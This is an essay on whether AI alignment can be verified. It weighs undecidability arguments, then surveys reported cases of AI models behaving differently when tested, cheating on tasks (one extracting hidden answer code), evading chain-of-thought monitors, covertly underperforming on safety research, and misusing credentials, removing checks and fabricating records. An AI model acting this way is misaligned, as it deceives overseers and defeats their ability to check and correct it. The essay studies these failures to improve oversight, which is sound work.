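In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) accept Rice's theorem but emphasise that it concerns judging arbitrary programs, whereas developers choose which programs to write. Developers can start from components with a proven guarantee and combine them only in ways that preserve it, which still allows for infinitely many systems. A later version appeared in *Scientific Reports* in 2025.

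Melo and colleagues care most about guaranteeing that a system halts. An ordinary network always finishes its calculation, but an agent that repeatedly feeds a network's output back into it may never stop, so they propose a counter that forces it to stop. Once a system is certain to halt on inputs of a fixed length, someone could in principle check every input. In practice this is infeasible, since even a 100-bit input has about 10<sup>30</sup> possible values.

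Melo and colleagues therefore also suggest a filter. Suppose that a second program, the judge, can determine whether any output is acceptable. The system runs the judge on each output before releasing it, and replaces any output that fails with a harmless one, such as a refusal. We then know that every released output satisfies the judge, even if we don't understand the network. The value of this guarantee depends on the judge, and they say that defining one is the main difficulty. A judge that checks outputs one at a time may also approve ten harmless-looking instructions that together explain how to make a poison.

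*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, a preprint by Gumbau Mezquita (2026), replies that halting doesn't solve the problem. Even if we can verify a system on one finite computer, no method can decide for every safety property whether it holds on all possible finite computers. This is correct, but engineers need to know about the computers they will use, and can verify the system again before moving it to another one.

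### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita worries that an AI might rewrite its own program. He applies Rice's theorem to the rewriting and shows that, under certain conditions, no method can decide for every system whether its next change will keep it safe. He concludes that only a system that has stopped changing what it does can have a lasting safety certificate.

This doesn't follow. A phrasebook program could rewrite itself every night to add another sentence, but be unable to add instructions. It would never stop changing, yet a short proof would show that it will never open the safe. Gumbau Mezquita could reply that a phrasebook isn't generally intelligent, and he says that limiting the permitted changes avoids his theorem but makes the system somewhat less capable. But then the obstacle is the system's freedom to make any change at all, rather than the fact that it changes.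 A developer could also make the system wait for a new check after each rewriting. Gumbau Mezquita thinks this could cause long delays, which is a good reason to expect developers to resist it.

He also argues that having one AI supervise another doesn't help, because a supervisor who can fully assess a general AI must be equally general and so needs its own supervisor, and so on without end. But checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. It takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to give 8,051, but anyone can check in a minute that 83 × 97 = 8,051. Similarly, a gatekeeper can require every program to come with a proof that it is safe, which computer scientists call proof-carrying code. The gatekeeper then only has to check proofs, which a simple program can do even if a far more capable system wrote them. As both Gumbau Mezquita and Pérez-Acle point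 out, the gatekeeper will also reject safe programs that lack a suitable proof.

### Do the theorems undermine themselves?

We accept Rice's theorem because of a proof, and the theorem does not imply that nobody can verify anything. If it did, it would discredit that proof and so undermine itself. A formal proof is a finite list of lines, each of which must be an axiom or follow from earlier lines by a stated rule. A program can check the lines one by one and is certain to finish, even though the search for a proof may go on for ever. Of the four claims that cannot all be true, the false one here is that good reason to believe the theorem is also good reason to distrust the faculty that supports it.

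Proof-carrying code depends on the same fact. So anyone who trusts the proof of Rice's theorem because every line follows has no general reason to reject a proof, checked in the same way, that a particular program will never open the safe.

Agarwal writes that no finite body of evidence can certify a property that must hold over an unbounded domain. This is reasonable if "evidence" means only the results of testing a system on particular inputs. If it also included proofs, the claim would undermine itself, since Agarwal's own theorems are about infinitely many systems and their proofs take only a few pages. It would also conflict with Agarwal's opening example, that we can prove a sorting program will put every list in order.

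Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, has made the wider claim that nobody can fully verify proofs, software or the behaviour of intelligent agents. According to Gumbau Mezquita, he introduced the term "unverifiability" for this in 2017. If the claim is true, nobody can fully verify the proofs that support it, including Turing's and Rice's.

Whether this undermines the claim depends on how much verification we need to believe something. If we need full verification, the claim removes our reason for accepting it. If a carefully checked proof is enough, even though the people and computers that checked it could have made a mistake, Yampolskiy can keep his claim, but then a carefully checked proof about an AI system is enough too. Brcic and Yampolskiy (2021) seem to intend the milder version in *Impossibility Results in AI*, since they conclude that such results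 rule out 100% guarantees. Hume's mathematician had no 100% guarantee either, but he still had good reason to be more confident each time a friend went over his proof.

### Can mathematics vouch for itself?

Gumbau Mezquita also relies on Kurt Gödel's two 1931 theorems about formal systems, which are sets of axioms with rules for drawing conclusions. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. Suppose a consistent system includes ordinary arithmetic and a program could list its axioms. By Gödel's first theorem, there are statements the system can neither prove nor disprove. By his second, the system can't prove its own consistency.

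Gumbau Mezquita infers from the first theorem that any such system used for verification will either fail to certify some safe AIs or issue false certificates. If so, we should prefer a system that fails to certify some safe AIs. Similarly, someone who buys only bridges with complete engineering records will reject some sound bridges but can still find one she can use.

The second theorem resembles Reid's point that we can't use a faculty to prove its own reliability. In an inconsistent system of the usual kind, we can prove every statement, including the statement that the system is consistent. So a proof of the system's consistency from within the system would give us no reason to trust the system, just as a man's claim to be honest gives us no reason to trust him.

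But the comparison fails in two ways. First, an honest man can say that he is honest, whereas a consistent system that meets Gödel's conditions can't prove its own consistency. Such a proof would show that the system is inconsistent. Second, mathematicians can go outside the system, for example by proving in set theory that the usual axioms of arithmetic are consistent. This won't reassure a person who doubts arithmetic, since she will probably doubt set theory even more, but it does show that the theorem concerns one system at a time. When the doubt is about all our faculties, we have nothing outside them to turn to.

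The lack of a proof is also not a sign that something is wrong, since every consistent system of this kind lacks one. Few proofs about programs need doubtful assumptions. For example, the proof that y never exceeds 1 used only subtraction and the fact that every number from 0 to 2 is either at most 1 or greater than 1.

### What the proof leaves out

Suppose y is the dose, in millilitres an hour, that the network sets for a patient's pump. We have proved that y never exceeds 1. We haven't proved that 1 millilitre an hour is safe for this patient, that the nurse loaded the right drug, or that the motor delivers the dose the network sets. Pérez-Acle makes a similar point about the safe, which stands for a specified event and not for harm in general.

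It may also be unclear what the specification should be. Großmann's (2026) preprint *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* describes an AI that helps a drug company improve how two proteins bind. As far as anyone knows, the work is harmless. Later a new disease appears that depends on a closely related binding, and the same ability becomes dangerous. No proof about the AI's program could have revealed this, because the relevant fact was about the disease.

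Großmann also argues that systems which are individually aligned can do harm together, and Franco and Gershenson reach a similar result about agents that are provably safe on their own. Suppose one agent backs up a firm's payroll to a shared folder every night, and another emails the contents of that folder to customers every morning. Each agent meets its specification, and a proof that it does would be correct. To prevent the leak, somebody would have to write a specification that covers both agents together.

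Großmann concludes that alignment is "not solvable", but the argument relies on worst-case results such as Agarwal's, and Großmann accepts that narrow problems may be solvable under restricted conditions. The point about specifications doesn't depend on undecidability, and would still apply if we had a fast and perfect method for checking every program. For instance, to find out whether the pump's motor follows the network's output, someone has to run the pump and measure what comes out.

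## Can AI systems be checked by tests and checkers that may themselves fail?

A language model, unlike a pump, may work differently when someone is measuring its output. Researchers have found that capable models often recognise tests, and that the reasoning models write down doesn't always show what causes their behaviour. Developers also leave more and more of the checking to other AI systems, which may have the same faults. Someone could conclude that nobody can verify that a capable model is safe. This argument rests on experiments, so we need to look at what they found.

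### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) looked for it in six openly available models, in their internal activity and in what they wrote. In the Olmo models, which researchers can examine at every stage of training, it was present before fine-tuning, grew during fine-tuning and then stayed level. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests*, reports that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly as much as American ones within a few months.

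A model may recognise a test without mentioning it, so *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) treats the number of mentions as a minimum estimate of how often models recognise tests. It also describes an experiment in which Anthropic suppressed signs of this awareness in its model Claude Sonnet 4.5. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, agree that awareness of being tested has already affected alignment test results.

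*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, describes giving two Anthropic models a task that offered an easy way to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of its attempts, but in only 7% when told at the start of the instructions that the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. The older Fable 5.1 hardly changed, cheating in 57% of attempts without this statement and 53% with it. This comparison used a single task, and peralice calls the work very tentative.

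Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' decisions in an OpenAI safety test with their decisions in comparable real use. All six did worse in the test. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the test measured whether models respect warnings, and the gaps ranged from 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. The models wrote that they were being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of real ones.

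The models' behaviour depended on the purpose they inferred for the test. They respected the warnings in 61.3% of the attempts in which they identified the purpose correctly, but in only 22.8% of those in which they inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions. This may be because a model will ignore a warning if it infers that an attacker might have written it. Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models. Saying only that this was an evaluation made no significant difference, but stating the right purpose or a wrong one shifted the results substantially in opposite directions.

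A recognisable test can therefore be too lenient or too harsh. It can still help to compare models, since OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better in this test also tended to do better in real use.

### Three scores for one model

The research organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. In June 2026 METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and caught it cheating more often than any other public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

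METR usually counts cheating as failure, and on that rule it estimates Sol's time horizon at about 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. If it excludes the attempts that involved cheating, it loses all its data on several long tasks, and the estimate rises to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours. If it counts cheating as success, the estimate is more than 270 hours.

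METR doesn't consider any of these numbers robust. The lowest may be too low, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it honestly. The highest includes tasks that the model didn't actually do. METR nevertheless concluded that Sol's abilities in software and research were not far beyond those of other leading models. It relied on the long-term trend and on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied.

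### Can we read a model's reasoning instead?

Many models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they act. Developers use automated monitors to search it for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (September 2026) reported that such monitoring was harder with GPT-6 Astra than with Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to avoid detection, it could deliberately do badly in a test without the monitors flagging it, and it sometimes evaded them while carrying out sabotage tasks.

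These findings come largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI also found that Astra kept to its permitted tasks better than Sol did, and that it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. But suppose, for illustration, that monitors detect 80% of Sol's serious misbehaviour and only 40% of Astra's. Astra would then receive half as many flags even if it misbehaved just as often. Astra may well be better behaved, but we can't tell this from the number of flags unless we also know how much misbehaviour the monitors miss.

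In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi quotes OpenAI's report that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than its predecessor and was better at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests. He thinks such monitoring has lost its value where it matters most, or soon will. He grants that monitors with access to a model's actions as well as its reasoning can still catch particular attempts at sabotage or escape, at least for now.

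### Do these findings discredit themselves?

We learned from testing AI models that they recognise tests and evade monitors. If such tests were worthless, we would have no reason to believe this. The claim that we can learn nothing about a model from tests therefore undermines itself, at least for someone who believes it only because of such test results.

The experiments support a narrower claim, that good behaviour in a test a model can recognise is weak evidence of good behaviour elsewhere. None of them relied on such good behaviour as evidence. Peralice changed one sentence and counted how often the model cheated, and Hsu and Arnesen compared a test with real use. Fable 5.2 could have recognised peralice's task as a test even without the added sentence, but if it had always done so, the sentence should have made little difference. Unnoticed awareness would therefore tend to hide a real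 effect in an experiment like this rather than produce a false one.

### Failures and clean results

Evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested, can make a pass much weaker evidence that the model is sound. Suppose that sound models always pass a certain test, faulty ones fail it 90% of the time, and a model is initially equally likely to be either. A pass raises the odds that the model is sound to 10 to 1. Now suppose that faulty models recognise the test 80% of the time and always pass when they do. A faulty model then has an 82% chance of passing, so a pass raises the odds to only about 1.2 to 1. A failure still proves that the model is faulty, because sound models never fail.

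METR found Sol's open cheating somewhat reassuring, because a developer that catches such faults would probably also catch more dangerous ones. METR says it could become more worried if future models showed far fewer faults, because those models might have learned to evade detection.

A clean test result can give METR some reassurance. If failing a test makes it more likely that a model is faulty, passing must make it less likely, since a test can't be evidence of a fault whatever the result. But passing can make one particular kind of fault more likely. Suppose that of 100 models, 50 are sound, 40 misbehave openly and 10 hide their misbehaviour. If tests catch only the 40, then 10 of the 60 models that pass are hiding misbehaviour, or about 17%. A clean result therefore lowers the chance that a model is faulty from 50% to 17%, but raises the chance that it is hiding a fault from 10% to 17%.

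Training can make this worse. If developers retrain the 40 models until they pass, and half become sound while the other half only learn to hide their faults, all 100 models will pass but 30 will have hidden faults. METR says that to find out whether this has happened, evaluators need deep access to a developer's internal systems, which ordinary testing before release doesn't give them.

### When the test is wrong

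If a test is wrong, failing it proves nothing about the model. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems that developers widely used to compare models. Each problem comes from a real fault in open-source software, and automatic tests check whether a model has repaired it. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after three experts had reviewed each problem.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) reported an audit of 138 problems that one of its models had not consistently solved in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious defects in 59.4% of the problems. Some tests required a detail that the problem never mentioned, such as a particular function name, and others checked for features that nobody had asked for. Many of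 the failures were therefore due to faulty tests.

Some successes were misleading too. Every leading model that OpenAI examined could reproduce the original human repair, or details of the problem's wording, for at least some problems. This showed that the models had been trained on those problems. Nobody could have found either fault from the scores alone, because a model that reproduces a memorised answer gets the same mark as one that works it out. Engineers had to read the problems, and investigators had to compare the models' output with the published repairs. *SWE-bench Verified*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, now also labels the benchmark as flawed.

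OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-Bench Pro, then audited that as well and withdrew its recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 public tasks are broken. A review by AI systems and a human researcher identified 200 broken tasks, and a separate group of engineers identified 249. The engineers judged each task before seeing the AI system's analysis, so their review was a useful check on it. But both reviews covered only the 286 tasks an automatic filter had picked out, so neither could find faults in the other 445.

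### Checkers from the same shop

A developer who won't rely on one language model unless a second has checked it faces Reid's question about faculties "out of the same shop": why trust the second more than the first? She can answer by pointing to a relevant difference between them. For example, the second model may have an easier task or a good record of finding faults that people planted. But if the two models have the same blind spots, the second will approve the mistakes the first is most likely to make.

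Suppose that each of two checkers misses 10% of faults. How many they both miss depends on why they miss them:

- If their misses are independent, both miss 10% of 10%, which is 1%.
- If they share every blind spot, both miss the same 10%, and the second checker adds nothing.
- If half of each one's misses have a common cause, that cause makes both miss 5% of faults. Each must miss another 5% of all faults by itself, which is about 5.3% of the remaining 95%. Both miss 5.3% of 5.3% of that remainder by coincidence, or about 0.3% of all faults. Together they miss about 5.3%.

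More checkers of the same kind won't help much in the last case. A third independent checker would reduce the share of errors that all of them miss from 1% to 0.1%, but a hundred checkers with the same blind spot would still miss 5%.

Language models seem to share many of their mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared how 71 models answered more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one time in three expected by chance. More accurate models agreed in their mistakes more often, even when they came from different companies.

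A model that marks another model's work may approve wrong answers because it shares the same errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used nine models as judges of other models' answers. All nine gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers allowed for accuracy. One judge estimated that a smaller model from its own family was right 71% of the time and a model from another family 67%, although the model from the other family was more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the test.

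Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked AI judges to choose the better of two responses. Their main panel consisted of five small models, each with two styles of instruction, which made ten judges. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no connection and 1 means that two judges err on exactly the same cases. The number of independent judges that would provide as much information is

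n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

where n is the number of judges and r the average correlation. For this panel it comes to about 3.5.

Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were right 91% to 93% of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so by the same formula they were worth about 1.4 independent judges. With that correlation, two checkers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss about 6%. We can't assume that models searching for dangerous behaviour would have the same correlation, and Hossain and colleagues warn against applying their figures to very different tasks.

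Choosing a model from another company therefore isn't enough to make a check independent, and choosing a different kind of AI system may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with programs built specifically for judging and found that their errors were correlated too. Some apparent errors may be mistakes in the answer key, as they were in SWE-bench Verified. Hossain and colleagues tested the effect of such mistakes by changing up to 10% of the correct answers at random. This hardly altered the correlation, but a systematic bias in the answers could still have misled them.

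### AI systems in alignment research

Some developers also use AI systems to do alignment research, where an unnoticed fault could affect later models. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, by thezvi, quotes an OpenAI report on how Astra did this work. Researchers noticed that it added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions and reported obstacles that didn't exist. Its chain of thought usually contained no obvious decision to do badly, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misaligned.

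OpenAI then gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety tasks and about 16% on the capabilities tasks. Telling it to be careful widened the gap by half. Marcus Williams, whom thezvi quotes, says there is no evidence that this was strategic. He suggests that the model may find the tasks suspicious but not want to refuse them openly. OpenAI could detect the gap by comparing the results, without knowing its cause or relying on the model's chain of thought.

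AI systems can be useful checkers when people can confirm what they find. OpenAI has auditing agents that search for misbehaviour in its other models. Infobae reports that these agents caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. An engineer can look at a fabricated record herself, so the finding doesn't depend on how reliable the auditor is. If the auditor finds nothing, we have to ask how often it misses faults and whether our other checks miss the same ones.

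### What would count as an independent check?

A developer can estimate how independent two checkers are by planting faults and counting how many both checkers miss. If each misses 100 out of 1,000 planted faults, about 10 shared misses would suggest that they fail independently. About 53 would suggest that half of each checker's misses have a common cause, and 100 that the second checker adds nothing to the first. This is a better test than counting how often the checkers agree, since Roxanne's gauge always agreed with the beliefs she had taken from it. But the test covers only the kinds of fault that someone thought of planting.

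Combining very different checkers can help, but a good check has to be accurate as well as independent. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only about 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small ones. But the small models were much less accurate, and a majority vote of the three leading models was right slightly more often than a vote of a mixed panel of eleven.

Outside evaluators can be independent of a developer's interests and still share its methods. In November 2026 OpenAI agreed to let four organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, work inside the company. Thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* reports that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but may not request removals merely because a finding is unfavourable. This makes it harder for OpenAI to suppress bad news. But if an outside team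 used the same tests and the same AI judges as OpenAI, it would probably miss the same faults. Goodfire plans to examine what happens inside the models, which is more likely to reveal something that tests of behaviour miss.

Real use can expose faults that nobody thought to test for. In July 2026, OpenAI reported on an internal model that could work alone for very long periods. During limited, monitored use, the model behaved in unwanted ways that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, strengthened the safeguards and then restored access under continued monitoring. This kind of check works only if someone notices the misbehaviour before the model can do irreparable harm.
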